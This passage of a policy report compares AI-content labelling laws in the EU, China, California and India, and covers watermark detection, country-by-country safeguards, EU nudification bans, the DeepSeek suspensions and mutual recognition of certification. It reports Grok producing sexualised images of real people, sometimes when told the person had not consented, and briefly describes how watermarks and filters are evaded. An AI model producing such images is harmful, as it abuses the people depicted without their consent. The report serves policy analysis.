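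A watermark is a change to the pixels or sound that people do not notice. In a simple version, the AI company creates a secret pattern w that assigns +1 or −1 to each pixel, and makes each pixel one brightness level lighter or darker accordingly. The detector compares each pixel's brightness y with the picture's average ȳ and computes

score = (1/n) × Σ wᵢ(yᵢ − ȳ)

The score is close to 1 for a marked picture and close to 0 for an unmarked one, where the pluses and minuses nearly cancel out. If the picture has a million pixels whose brightness varies with a standard deviation of 50, chance typically moves the score by 50/√1,000,000 = 0.05, so a score of 1 clearly indicates a watermark.

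Nobody can compute the score without the pattern. Google's watermark, SynthID, uses neural networks instead of a fixed pattern, but its detector also recognizes only the marks it was built to find. Good watermarks survive compression and moderate cropping, but heavy editing or software designed to attack watermarks can destroy them.

### What the four sets of rules require

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI systems to mark their output so that software can detect it as artificial. Organisations and professionals who use those systems must tell people when content is a deepfake, but people who use AI privately do not have to. The act defines a deepfake as AI-made or AI-altered images, audio or video that resemble real people, places or events and would falsely seem authentic.

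These rules have applied since 2 August 2026, but systems already on the market by then had until 2 December to start marking their output (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). Independent experts set out the details in a voluntary code, the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026). It concludes that no single technique is good enough for most content, so companies that sign it use both signed metadata and a watermark. They also offer a free detector for their own marks.

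China's labeling rules took effect on 1 September 2025. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Measures for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025) require AI services to put visible notices on files that users download and hidden labels in the metadata. Under the mandatory technical standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *GB 45438-2025* (2025), a video must show its notice at the start for at least two seconds, and its metadata must have a field called "AIGC" that identifies the service and the file. Users who post AI-generated content must declare it (Loeb & Loeb, *China's AI Labeling Measures and Mandatory National Standards Take Effect September 1*, 2025).

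California's AI Transparency Act began to apply in August 2026, and the legislature rewrote much of it the following month. The new text, in CalMatters' *SB 1000* (2026), covers every publicly accessible generative AI system in the state. The previous version covered only systems with over a million monthly users. The new text also drops the duty to offer users a visible label. The hidden label must include the company, the system and its version, the time, a unique identifier, and whether the system created or altered the content. The California Legislature's *AB 853* adds duties for large platforms from 1 January 2027.

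India's rules took effect on 20 February 2026. Bar and Bench's *Centre amends IT Rules to regulate AI-generated content, takedown timelines reduced* describes a duty to label synthetic content prominently and, where feasible, to embed permanent metadata identifying the "computer resource" used to make it. Audio must begin with a spoken disclosure, according to Mondaq's *India's 2026 IT Rules on Synthetic Media*.

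| | Hidden mark | Visible notice | Duty of platforms | Public detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | From the AI company; signed metadata and a watermark under the code | From organisations and professionals who publish deepfakes | The code encourages them to keep metadata | Free, from each company that signs the code |
| China | From the AI service, in the national format; watermarks are optional | From the AI service | Check uploads for labels and add a notice | Not required |
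| California | From the AI company, compatible with industry standards | Not required | From 2027, find and show signed or similar data, and do not knowingly remove it | Free, from each AI company |
| India | From services that create synthetic content, where feasible | From the same services | Large networks ask users to declare synthetic content, check their answers and label it | Not required |

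The laws also cover different kinds of content. The EU and Chinese rules include text, while California's labels apply only to images, audio and video. Hogan Lovells' *India introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3-hour takedown for illegal content* (2026) describes India's rules as covering audio and visual content. Text is the hardest to mark because text pasted into a chat carries no metadata. The EU code exempts text shorter than 200 tokens from watermarking and lets companies restrict text detectors to experts, since false results are more likely.

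The EU and California coordinated their rules on hidden marks. The chairs of the group that wrote the EU code's marking rules called them "aligned" with California's law (Office of Senator Josh Becker, *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1*, 2026). Neither law names C2PA, but IPTC (2026), a news media standards body, concluded that C2PA was the only technology that met the code's requirement for signed metadata. China chose its own format. A file can hold both formats, so it can meet all of these rules at once, but software that looks for one format may ignore the other.

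### A video made in Chengdu, edited in Los Angeles and watched in Lyon

Suppose a man in Chengdu uses a Chinese AI tool to make a realistic video of a fire at a real hospital in Lyon. He sends it to an agency in Los Angeles making an advertisement for fire alarms. The agency removes the first three seconds, uses an American AI tool to add a burning ambulance, and posts the result on a large social network. People in Lyon see it and think the hospital is on fire.

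| Step | Label the law requires | Does it survive? | Can the next system read it? | Break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Chinese tool makes the video | A visible notice and the AIGC field | The agency cuts the notice; the field survives only if the American tool copies it | Only if the American tool supports the Chinese format | Missing connection |
| The American tool alters it | A hidden disclosure that the tool altered the video | A watermark probably does; signed metadata does only if the network keeps it | Signed metadata, yes; a watermark only with the right detector | Loss of meaning |
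| The agency posts it for viewers in Lyon | A deepfake notice from the agency | Yes, if the agency puts it in the picture | Viewers can read it | Missing connection if the agency omits it and the network shows nothing |

The first break occurs inside the American tool, because California's law requires the tool to label its own output but not to preserve another company's label. If the tool's maker has signed the EU code, it has promised to keep existing metadata that it can recognise through open standards, but it is unclear whether that includes the Chinese field. The field's format is public, but a tool built for C2PA may not check for it.

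If the Chinese field disappears, the American label causes the second break. It accurately records that the tool altered a video, so someone in Lyon who inspects the label may reasonably conclude that the fire was real and that AI added only the ambulance. In SB 1000, California's legislators warned of a similar danger, that conflicting visible and hidden information damages trust, but here the labels don't conflict, because the Chinese one is gone.

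The third break depends on the agency and the network. The agency uses AI professionally and its video reaches people in the EU, so it probably has to disclose the deepfake under Article 50. A French regulator may struggle to enforce this in Los Angeles, though. The AI Act can also cover a foreign AI company when people use its system's output in the EU, but the act's preamble refers to output intended for use there. The maker of a tool sold only in China could argue that it didn't intend this.

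From January 2027, California will require the network to look for provenance data that follows a widely adopted specification from an established standards body. The rule should preserve the American label if that label uses C2PA. The Chinese field might also qualify, since a national standards body adopted it and services across China use it, but the legislators probably did not have it in mind. The network could also show labels only to users in California, in which case the Lyon viewers would benefit only if the company chose to apply the law worldwide.

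All of these breaks could be fixed without violating any law in the example, so none is a conflict between laws. The Chinese tool could add a C2PA statement beside its AIGC field, the American tool could copy both, and the agency could keep a notice on screen throughout the advertisement.

Notices that survive can still be hard to interpret. Chinese law allows a label to use either "AI" or the Chinese characters for artificial intelligence, and few people in Lyon would understand the characters. For audio, the Chinese standard also allows a rhythm of short, long, short, short, which is Morse code for "AI". Under the EU code, audio should carry a spoken disclaimer until Europe has a common sound of its own.

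Chinese platforms also distinguish three degrees of certainty. They label content as AI-generated if its metadata identifies it as such, as possibly AI-generated if only the user declares it, and as suspected if the platform finds other traces. A foreign system with a single yes-or-no field would have to record "suspected" content as either AI-generated or not. A European video with no AIGC field might get a "suspected" label in China, or none, even if its maker had signed a C2PA statement that it was artificial.

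### Tests of platforms and detectors

In October 2025, the Washington Post took a video made with OpenAI's Sora and carrying C2PA metadata, and uploaded it to eight social networks. Only YouTube indicated that the video was artificial, and viewers had to open the description to see this. In a larger audit the same year, Indicator, a publication about online deception, published 516 AI-generated posts on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled about 30 per cent of them.

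The first test used a single video, and neither test used a random sample of what people see online. But several of the companies involved had publicly supported C2PA, so the results show how little they did with it voluntarily. Both tests took place before the EU and California duties began, so they cannot show whether the laws have helped.

Evidence on detectors is more limited. In January 2026, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, removed the visible watermark from 20 Sora videos and showed them to chatbots. Grok failed to recognise them as artificial 95 per cent of the time, ChatGPT 92.5 per cent and Google's Gemini 78 per cent. ChatGPT did badly even though OpenAI also made Sora. The test is relevant because many people ask chatbots whether a video is real, but a chatbot is not a dedicated detector, and a company's own tool may do much better on its own videos.

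If a company's detector finds no watermark, the video may be real, or it may come from another company's system. IPTC notes that fact-checkers have to upload a picture to each company's detector in turn. If a fact-checker tried 50 detectors, and each wrongly flagged one real video in a thousand, about one real video in twenty would be wrongly flagged by at least one of them.

The EU code requires companies that sign it to connect their detectors by 2 February 2027. They can adopt a common way to send queries to the right detector, put a public "signpost" in each file to show which detector to use, build a shared detector, or use an equally good alternative. Each option works as a gateway, since companies keep their own watermarks. A signpost would also reduce false alarms, because the fact-checker would need only one detector. If someone destroyed the signpost, the fact-checker would have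 to try every detector.

This will not cover every company. The European Commission (2026) listed 103 organisations that had signed the code's rules for AI providers by 18 November, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The list did not include ByteDance, Kuaishou, Alibaba and Tencent, which make some of the most popular Chinese video tools. These companies still have to obey Article 50 when they sell AI systems in the EU, but they have not promised to connect their detectors by February. The fact-checker in Lyon might therefore be able to identify the American edit but have no way to check for a watermark from Chengdu.

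Companies can also reduce the number of different watermarks by sharing one. *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026), written by Google's head of EU government affairs, lists Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao, NVIDIA and OpenAI as partners in Google's work on transparency across platforms. If they all used Google's SynthID watermark, one detector could recognise content from all of them. But one successful attack could then remove all their watermarks, and Google would control a tool that its competitors and many journalists depended on.

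### Could labels identify people to governments?

A label that traces a video to its maker would help police find a fraudster, but it would also help a government find someone who had used AI to mock it. This fear is reasonable in India, where the rules require identifying the computer resource used to make a video. That phrase could mean the AI service or a particular person's device. In China, an AI service may give users a copy without the visible notice if they accept responsibility for labelling it. The service must then record who received the copy and keep that record for at least six months.

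Supporters of labels reply that viewers need to know what made the video, not who asked for it. The EU code encourages companies to leave private information out of the label and to keep any that a user adds separate from the AI mark. It makes logs of output optional and requires companies to delete content as soon as they have checked it. California's detectors may not reveal personal information contained in a label unless the person it concerns has expressly agreed.

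This reply is only partly convincing. California requires a unique identifier in every file. The identifier doesn't name the user, but if the company also records which account produced each file, a court or government could order it to reveal who the user is. Whether a label protects anonymity depends on records outside the file and on the laws of every country that can demand them. Viewers in Lyon would learn just as much from an identifier for the AI system that had no link to an account.

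A mark that identified users could also create a true conflict. If India required AI companies to embed data about a user's device in AI-generated content, a company might have no legal basis under the GDPR to embed that data for people in Europe. It could avoid the conflict by adding the data only for users in India, unless India required it in every video available there.

### What labels can do about deliberate deception

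People who want to deceive others can avoid labels. They can run an open model on their own computer and switch off its watermark, or take a screenshot to remove the metadata. They can also use UnMarker, software published in 2025 by Kassis and Hengartner of the University of Waterloo, which removes watermarks from images without access to the detector. After its attack, the most resistant watermark they tested was detectable in only 43 per cent of images.

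People who want to deceive can also forge a label or misuse a real one. If someone uses an AI editor to make a tiny change to a genuine video of police violence, the editor may mark the video as AI-altered, and officials can dismiss it as fake. The EU code requires companies to test whether others can copy or misuse their marks, but it is harder to prevent a correct mark on a barely altered video. California's law partly addresses this by exempting minor changes such as cropping and colour correction.

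The strongest argument for labels is that most misleading content does not come from determined forgers. The agency in Los Angeles wanted to sell fire alarms, and a label that stayed attached would have prevented a panic it never intended. Labels also make deception harder, especially if open models come with watermarks that users have to remove. From 2027, California will bar websites that host AI models from knowingly offering systems that don't add the required disclosures. Labels help less with images that cause harm even when everyone knows they are fake, such as sexual images of real people, which some jurisdictions ban.

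The reply is weaker if people take a missing label as proof that a video is real. Suppose 20 of every 100 videos are AI-generated. If viewers see labels on 30 per cent of those, as in Indicator's audit, 14 of the 94 unlabelled videos are AI-generated, or about 15 per cent. If viewers see labels on 90 per cent, only 2 of the 82 unlabelled videos are, or about 2 per cent. People would then have good reason to trust unlabelled videos, and a forger who avoided the label would benefit from that trust.

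Signing genuine recordings would help with this. California will require new cameras and phones to offer it from 2028, so a photographer could prove where a video came from and viewers could be more cautious about unsigned ones. But phones and cameras already in use will not have it, and a witness to a real hospital fire may have good reasons not to sign anything. The signature would be useful abroad only if foreign platforms kept it and could read it.

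## Safeguards and withdrawal orders that apply in only some countries

Labels do little about fake nude photos of real people, so governments also try to stop AI systems from making them, either by requiring safeguards or ordering a service off their market. These measures usually apply inside one territory, but the person who makes a picture may live outside it.

### Four ways to follow different rules with one model

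An AI company can run one model worldwide and still treat users differently by country. When a request arrives, the company's server works out the country from the user's internet address, and may check it against the phone number or payment card on the account. It then loads that country's rules, and a filter blocks any request or answer that breaks them. The location check is the weak point, because a virtual private network (VPN) sends a user's traffic through a server abroad, so the request seems to come from that server's country.

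| Approach | What it costs | How people get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Filters chosen by user location | Little computing, but staff must follow each country's law | A VPN or a foreign account |
| Separate versions of the model | Training, testing and updating each version | Access to the other version |
| Delayed or withheld release | Lost sales, and users who go without | A VPN, or a copy that someone reposts |
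| The strictest rule everywhere | Lawful uses lost in countries that allow them | Jailbreaks or a rival's product |

A national withdrawal order can be easy enough to evade that the evasion shows up in statistics. In spring 2023, Italy's data protection authority made OpenAI withdraw ChatGPT there. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that the output of Italian programmers on the code-sharing site GitHub fell by about half for two working days and then recovered, while Italians' use of tools for bypassing blocks rose.

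If a company applies the strictest country's rule everywhere, users cannot avoid it by using a VPN to appear to be in another country. But this would be a bad policy if it covered every subject. A company that applied the strictest speech law worldwide would hold users in Canada to China's limits on political criticism.

### Grok's sexualised images

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began replying to women's photos by asking Grok, xAI's chatbot, to show the women in bikinis or less. Grok posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok had made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days. The Center did not establish how many of them showed real people without their consent.

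Governments reacted within days, each under its own law. India sent X a formal notice on 2 January and demanded a report within 72 hours, according to The Jakarta Post's *Elon Musk's Grok faces global scrutiny for sexualized AI deepfakes* (2026). The European Commission told X to keep all its documents about Grok, according to Storyboard18's *Indonesia and Malaysia block Grok over surge in non-consensual AI-generated sexual imagery*. The Commission opened a formal investigation on 26 January. Indonesia and Malaysia became the first countries to block Grok, and *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds* (Ng and Tarigan, 2026) describes both blocks. Malaysia's regulator objected that X relied on users to report bad images and had not dealt with the risks in Grok's design, according to Marketing-Interactive.

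The British media regulator, Ofcom, also opened an investigation. Engadget's *UK regulator Ofcom opens a formal investigation into X over CSAM scandal* quotes Ofcom as examining whether X had met its duties "to protect people in the UK". Ofcom therefore could not examine whether X had protected people in other countries, such as a woman in Jakarta targeted by a user in London.

On 9 January, X limited image-making through Grok's public account to paying subscribers. Five days later it announced that the account would no longer edit photos of real people to put them in revealing clothes (Abo Marq, 2026, *Indonesia and Malaysia Ban X’s Grok After Backlash Over Creating Undressed Images*). X applied that restriction to all users. It also blocked users from generating images of real people in bikinis or underwear, but only where such images are illegal. Malaysia and Indonesia restored access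 to Grok within about three weeks of blocking it.

The regional block had a flaw that better software could not fix. X applied the block according to the user's location, because it usually cannot tell where the person in the photo lives. A British woman's protection therefore depended on the law in the country where a stranger was using Grok. X also had to decide for itself which countries' laws forbade the images.

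In January, nine Reuters reporters in the United States and Britain tested the changes by giving Grok photos of themselves and one another, often telling it that the person in the photo had not consented. Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of the first 55 prompts, and for 29 of 43 prompts about two weeks later. Unlike the chatbot, Grok's public account on X had become much more restrained. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama refused similar requests, so effective safeguards were technically possible. The samples are too small to show whether Grok improved between the two rounds, and the tests did not measure how often ordinary users succeeded.

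In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that an investigation still found explicit AI-generated content on Grok's platform. Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies in November over what they called inadequate safeguards, according to Outlook India's *'Weak Safeguards Were A Feature'* (2026).

### The EU ban on "nudification" apps

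The Grok dispute added to pressure in the EU to ban the tools themselves, including "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photos into realistic nudes. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) added such apps, and systems that generate child sexual abuse material, to the AI Act's list of prohibited practices. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover.

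A company breaks the new rule if it offers a system in the EU for making intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent. It also breaks the rule if its safeguards are inadequate and such images are a foreseeable and repeatable result of using its system without significant technical changes. The ban can cover a general chatbot like Grok as well as a site that advertises undressing people in photos. Safeguards count as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the images or make them sufficiently unlikely. Private individuals who make images for themselves fall outside the AI Act, though criminal law may apply to them.

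*The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reports that nine of the ten most-visited nudification sites still opened in Germany and Italy on the morning the ban took effect. The testers gave ten sites an AI-generated photo of a person who does not exist. None rejected it because of its content, and six showed a nude result for free. Using this photo protected real people, but the test did not prove a violation because the ban covers only identifiable people. The sites mostly asked users to tick a box confirming consent, which is weak evidence of a working safeguard.

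According to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026), the only site that had apparently gone offline was under Estonian law. One site on one day is weak evidence, but it fits the finding in *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) that most of the harm occurs on small sites, many of them offshore. A regulator can fine a company with an office in Tallinn much more easily than an anonymous operator on another continent.

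Offshore sites still depend on larger companies, and Mantzarlis found that they used services from Cloudflare and Google. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply* announced requests for information to Apple's and Google's app stores, Google Search and Meta about how they keep such apps from spreading. Shultz and colleagues also want legal duties for app stores, payment firms, hosts and domain registrars. Regulating these companies would make the sites harder to find and less profitable, even if the operators didn't cooperate. But if a search engine hides a site only in Europe, people elsewhere can still find it easily.

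### Harms to the user and harms to someone else

A local safeguard works best when the user is also the person at risk. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice about medicines, a filter for users in France protects patients there whether or not Brazil has the same filter, unless they evade it.

When the victim is somebody else, the filter protects local people only from users who are also local. Let q be the share of potential abusers of a country's residents who live where the safeguard applies, and e the share of those who get round it. The safeguard stops

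q × (1 − e)

of the abuse. Suppose one user in five evades a French filter. It stops 80 per cent of the harm from bad medical advice, because all the people at risk are local users (q = 1). If 90 per cent of those who would make fake nudes of French schoolgirls are in France, many of them classmates, it stops 72 per cent. If only 10 per cent of those who would attack French hospitals with an AI model are in France, it stops 8 per cent of the attacks.

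Fake nudes therefore fall between the other two cases, and a national rule can prevent more of the harm than a country's share of site visits suggests. In October, the EU accounted for 6.3 million of the more than 38 million visits to the nudification sites, about one in six. Blocking every visit from the EU would probably prevent much more than a sixth of the abuse of Europeans, because abusers often know their victims and so are likely to be in the EU too.

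Public figures are more exposed to strangers abroad. Shultz and colleagues searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and linked 46 women and four men to deepfake pornography. Eight women appeared in manipulated images that were still online, and 22 members had their names or portraits on pages that advertised tools for making such images.

### Italy, South Korea and DeepSeek

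In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that rivalled leading American ones, and its chatbot app became popular worldwide. Italy's data protection authority asked what the company did with users' data. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On 30 January the authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. South Korea's regulator instead persuaded DeepSeek to suspend new downloads from 15 February.

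| Way to use the model | Italy | South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| New downloads from app stores | Unavailable from the day before the order | Suspended until 28 April |
| DeepSeek's servers, through the website or an installed app | The order covered Italians' data, but DeepSeek denied that EU law applied | Still available |
| Model weights on a user's own computer | Not covered | Not covered |
| Copies of the model on another company's servers | Not covered | Not covered |

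The South Korean suspension led DeepSeek to change its practices. The regulator found that DeepSeek had sent users' prompts to a company affiliated with ByteDance without the users' consent. DeepSeek stopped the transfers and published a privacy policy in Korean, and the app returned to the stores after about ten weeks. A company that wants customers in a country has a reason to negotiate even if it has no office there.

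Neither measure restricted R1's weights, which anyone could download. Microsoft offered R1 on its own cloud service within days of the release, and the American company Perplexity soon published a version with the Chinese political censorship removed. This left little of a gap in privacy protection, because the Italian and South Korean regulators were worried about prompts being sent to China, and someone who runs R1 at home sends none there.

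Suspending an app would leave a serious gap if the danger lay in what the model could do, because a criminal could still use the downloaded weights to write malware. According to Mantzarlis, at least two of the nudification sites use a model they label as Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. If Alibaba stopped distributing Qwen, those sites could keep running their copies.

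EU lawmakers tried to account for this by making a developer's duties after someone gets round its safeguards depend partly on how it released the system, including whether it was open source. Koever (2026) explains in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* that anyone who deliberately removes the safeguards becomes responsible for the modified system, which counts as a new one. AlgorithmWatch had warned that making the original developers liable for every misuse would cripple open research and favour the largest companies. The compromise is fair to developers, but regulators have to find whoever removed the safeguards, who may be anonymous and abroad.

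### Recall powers under the EU AI Act

Italy's order against DeepSeek did not bind other EU countries. DeepSeek had no European headquarters, so no single data protection authority took the lead. Berlin's commissioner did not ask Apple and Google to remove the app in Germany until June 2025, five months after Italy's order.

Under the EU's AI Act, an order from one country can protect people in all 27 member states if the company obeys it. *Article 79*, as published by the European Commission, lets a national authority that finds an AI system in breach order the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most. If the problem extends beyond the authority's territory, it must inform the Commission and the other member states. The company must fix every affected system it has put on the EU market.

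If the company does not obey, the authority can ban the system at home at once and notify the others. Where the breach is of a prohibition such as the nudification ban, the other countries and the Commission have 30 days to object. If nobody does, the act treats the measure as justified, and every member state must restrict the system too. For an uncooperative company, the time from the first order to that point could be

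21 days to comply + 30 days for objections = 51 days

plus however long each country takes to act. For other breaches the objection period is three months. If somebody objects, the Commission decides whether the ban was justified, within 60 days of the notice for prohibited practices and six months for the rest.

The EU's AI Office supervises systems built into very large online platforms, which include X, and most systems whose maker also developed the underlying general-purpose model, so it probably supervises both versions of Grok. National authorities can ask the AI Office to act, but it has up to four months to tell them whether it will. *Article 93*, also published by the European Commission, allows the Commission to ask developers of general-purpose models to restrict, withdraw or recall them. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million,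 whichever is higher. Some federal bills in the United States would create comparable powers.

These powers depend on authorities that are still getting started. As of 2 December, Austria had not named a body to enforce the nudification ban, according to Grüne (2026), the country's Green party. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) had already noted researchers' concern that the act's reliance on national authorities could make enforcement uneven.

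An order under the act has no automatic effect outside the EU. A Canadian regulator may read about a recall in the news, but the act doesn't oblige it to respond or require the company to recall the model in Canada. If the model runs only on the company's servers, the company can switch it off everywhere in minutes, so a voluntary worldwide recall is easy. Once people have downloaded the weights, a recall can only stop further official downloads.

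### Do strict markets set the global standard?

European rules can spread to other countries when companies choose to follow them there too, which the legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the "Brussels effect". A market can set the standard for others if it is large, has strict rules and can enforce them, and regulates something that cannot easily move elsewhere, such as sales to consumers. Companies must also find it impractical to make a separate product for that market. Apple, for example, put USB-C sockets on new iPhones worldwide ahead of an EU law requiring them.

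Whether this happens with AI depends largely on the last condition. Let L be what a company would lose by applying the strict rule where no law requires it, and S the cost of treating the strict market separately. A company that cares only about profit will apply the rule everywhere if

L < S

Suppose L is $20 million a year. If the rule requires a different training process, and a second model would cost $100 million a year, the company will train one model to the strict standard. If the rule only requires an output filter, and a separate setting costs $1 million a year, the company will turn on the filter only in the strict market.

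Grok provides evidence both for and against Bradford's theory. X stopped all users from using Grok's public account to undress real people in images, which supports the theory, though the pressure came from several continents at once and California had opened its own investigation. But X blocked the generation of new images of this kind only where they were illegal. In response to Italy in 2023, OpenAI likewise let all users keep their chats out of training but introduced its age check for new users only in Italy.

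Strict rules can also make companies withhold a product. In 2024 Meta's licence for Llama 3.2 excluded people and companies based in the EU from the versions that could process images, and Apple launched its AI features in the United States months before they reached European iPhones. Both companies blamed European regulation. Facebook's pause in scanning messages removed a safeguard, but only in the EU. People elsewhere gained no protection from the European rules in any of these cases.

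The Brussels effect is therefore least reliable for filters on what a model produces, because companies can easily switch them on in some countries and not others. A country can still enforce its own rule against fake nudes made by classmates, but that won't work for cyberattacks from abroad. The filter that would protect a hospital in Lyon has to work wherever the attacker is, and French law has little power over a company that keeps the filter on in France and off elsewhere.

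## Accepting another country's safety checks: software, aircraft and medicines

A country has little power over how a company behaves abroad, but it decides which products may enter its own market. It can test every import itself or accept another country's check. Under mutual recognition, countries routinely accept each other's checks. Governments have done this for decades with security software, aircraft and medicines, and in two of those fields a serious mistake in one country has spread to others.

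### How countries build recognition

Suppose a Norwegian ministry wants to buy a router that a Canadian laboratory has tested. The ministry needs to know that the laboratory used requirements Norway would accept, so the two countries need the same standard, or at least very similar ones. It also needs some assurance that the laboratory is competent, which an accreditation body provides by checking the laboratory's staff, equipment and methods. But Canadian officials supervise the laboratory, and Norway can't be sure those officials are strict enough unless outsiders sometimes watch them work.

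The two countries then have to agree on which products and tests the arrangement covers, and on what happens if one loses confidence in the other. Without a way to withdraw, a country would have to keep accepting results it no longer trusted.

| | Common Criteria (security of IT products) | EU–US aircraft agreement | EU–US medicines agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | One international standard and test method | Separate but similar design rules | Separate but similar rules on manufacturing |
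| Who does the checking | Private laboratories, supervised by a national certifier | The aviation authorities, which leave some checks to the manufacturer | Government inspectors |
| Who checks the checkers | Experts from other member countries | The two authorities, through joint reviews | European auditors with American observers; EU officials for the US agency |
| Scope | Basic evaluations, and deeper ones that follow a shared profile | Aircraft designs, with closer review of new or critical features | Factory inspections for most human medicines and some veterinary ones |
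| Way out | A member may refuse a certificate, for example to protect classified information | The importing authority can investigate or ground an aircraft | Either side can inspect a factory anyway, or suspend an inspectorate |

### Security certificates and the 2014 cut

A government that buys a firewall cannot take it apart to check that it is secure. Under the Common Criteria, the manufacturer lists its security claims, a laboratory tests the product against them, and a national certifier reviews the laboratory's work. More than thirty countries recognise the resulting certificates. Drawing on experience as an evaluator in an American laboratory, Patel (2026) reports in *SoK* that an evaluation takes months or years and costs hundreds of thousands of dollars.

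If an evaluation costs $300,000 and ten governments would each have required their own, recognition saves the manufacturer $2.7 million. That probably overstates the usual saving, because many members have no laboratory and would have bought the product untested. Cyprus, for instance, joined in August 2025 as a country that accepts certificates but does not issue them, according to the Common Criteria Portal's *News and Events* (2025). The main benefit for a small country is access to test evidence it could not have produced itself.

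The certificate covers less than buyers often think. It applies to one version of the product, in one configuration, and only to the functions that the manufacturer chose to include. When the manufacturer releases a security patch, customers must either install it and leave the certified version, or stay on the certified version with a known vulnerability.

Assurance levels from EAL 1 to EAL 7 indicate the depth of an evaluation. At EAL 2, evaluators mostly read design documents, repeat some of the manufacturer's tests and look for known weaknesses. At EAL 4 they also examine source code, which takes more judgement, so two competent laboratories are more likely to disagree. From 2000, members accepted each other's certificates up to EAL 4.

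By 2012, some countries no longer trusted others' certificates at the higher levels, according to atsec's *Programming the Evaluation Robot* (2012), a blog post by a company that carries out these evaluations. In September 2012 the members' governing committee met in Paris and agreed to rely more on "collaborative protection profiles". Each profile sets common requirements for one type of product, such as firewalls, and governments, manufacturers and laboratories write it together. According to the CCRA Management Committee's *CCRA Vision Statement* (2012), the profiles should help make results repeatable and comparable. For everything else, the committee planned to limit recognition to EAL 2, and two countries objected.

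The limit took effect with the new arrangement on 8 September 2014, according to *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA*, a page by BSI, Germany's federal cybersecurity agency. Members now accept evaluations up to EAL 2 for any product, and up to EAL 4 only if a collaborative profile calls for it. If a German laboratory evaluates a database at EAL 4 without such a profile, other members need only recognise the EAL 2 part of the work.

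Critics thought this left the underlying problem unsolved. atsec (2013) argued that the arrangement had never properly specified how competent certifiers and laboratories had to be, or how anyone would check that their results were comparable. None of the 119 profiles then on the scheme's website was a collaborative one. The 2014 text also made it easier to become a certifier. Candidates previously had to show their work on two products at EAL 3 or 4, but could now use two at EAL 2. atsec's *The Spirit of the CCRA has not changed. Neither have the Disagreements* (2014) described this as a very low barrier.

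atsec earns money from evaluations, so it had a commercial reason to defend the deeper ones. Its main objection still seems right, since a narrower scope limits the damage a weak laboratory can do abroad but does not reveal which laboratory is weak. The members had no reliable way of finding out, however, and in that position it was sensible to recognise less. A group of European countries that knew each other's certifiers better kept a separate arrangement for higher levels, and the EU has since set up its own scheme.

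### One flaw in a billion chips

Certified products often contain other certified products. A passport may run certified software on a certified chip, and its evaluators rely on the chip's earlier evaluation. *Chain of trust* (Janovsky, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2024) traced these links through 5,394 certificates and found about a dozen components that at least a tenth of all certified products relied on.

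In 2017, researchers discovered a flaw, which they named ROCA, in a widely used software library from the German chipmaker Infineon. The library generated weak encryption keys, so anyone with enough computing power could work out a user's secret key from the public one and forge that person's electronic signature. Germany had certified chips containing the library, and France had certified the product used in Estonia's national identity card. The Estonian Information System Authority's *Estonia Offers Recommendations in the Light of eID Vulnerability* (2018) put the number of affected chips worldwide at a billion or more. About 800,000 were in Estonian cards, which more than half the population carried, and others were in identity documents in at least ten other countries and territories.

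The warning went to all EU governments on 20 June 2017, in a report from an Austrian company. The report named two affected smart-card products and the firm that had built them, but not the maker of the chip inside. *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023) shows why this did not help Estonia. Estonia's card was a different product with a different certified chip, and it shared only the faulty library with the two named products. Someone who followed the references from those products would have found over a hundred certificates, but not Estonia's. The Estonian government learned of the problem from the researchers more than two months later, shortly before an election in which people could vote online with the card.

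Estonia suspended the certificates on 760,000 cards in November. Because it had built a way to update cards over the internet, about 330,000 were working safely again a month later, according to the Estonian Information System Authority's *Estonia resolves its ID-card crisis* (2017).

Recognition did not create the flaw, and an Estonian laboratory would probably have missed it too. A second flaw in Infineon's library suggests as much. In 2024 the security laboratory NinjaLab showed that someone with a few minutes' physical access to a chip, and expensive equipment, could extract a secret key. That flaw, EUCLEAK, had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 evaluations at the highest levels. If each of them had had just a 5 per cent chance of catching it, independently of the others, the chance that all 80 would miss it was

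0.95⁸⁰ ≈ 0.017

or about one in sixty. More likely, the evaluators were looking in the same places, or relying on each other's earlier work. Another country that repeats the same evaluation adds little protection against a flaw of this kind.

Outsiders can't easily find out which explanation is right, because the laboratories' detailed reports are confidential. The manufacturer also chooses and pays the laboratory, which gives the laboratory a reason not to look too closely. Deeper evaluations do seem to have some benefit. In the 2023 study, Janovsky and colleagues found almost no relation between a product's assurance level and its number of known flaws, but flaws in products at higher levels tended to be less severe. This is only a correlation, and it covers only reported flaws.

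### The Boeing 737 MAX

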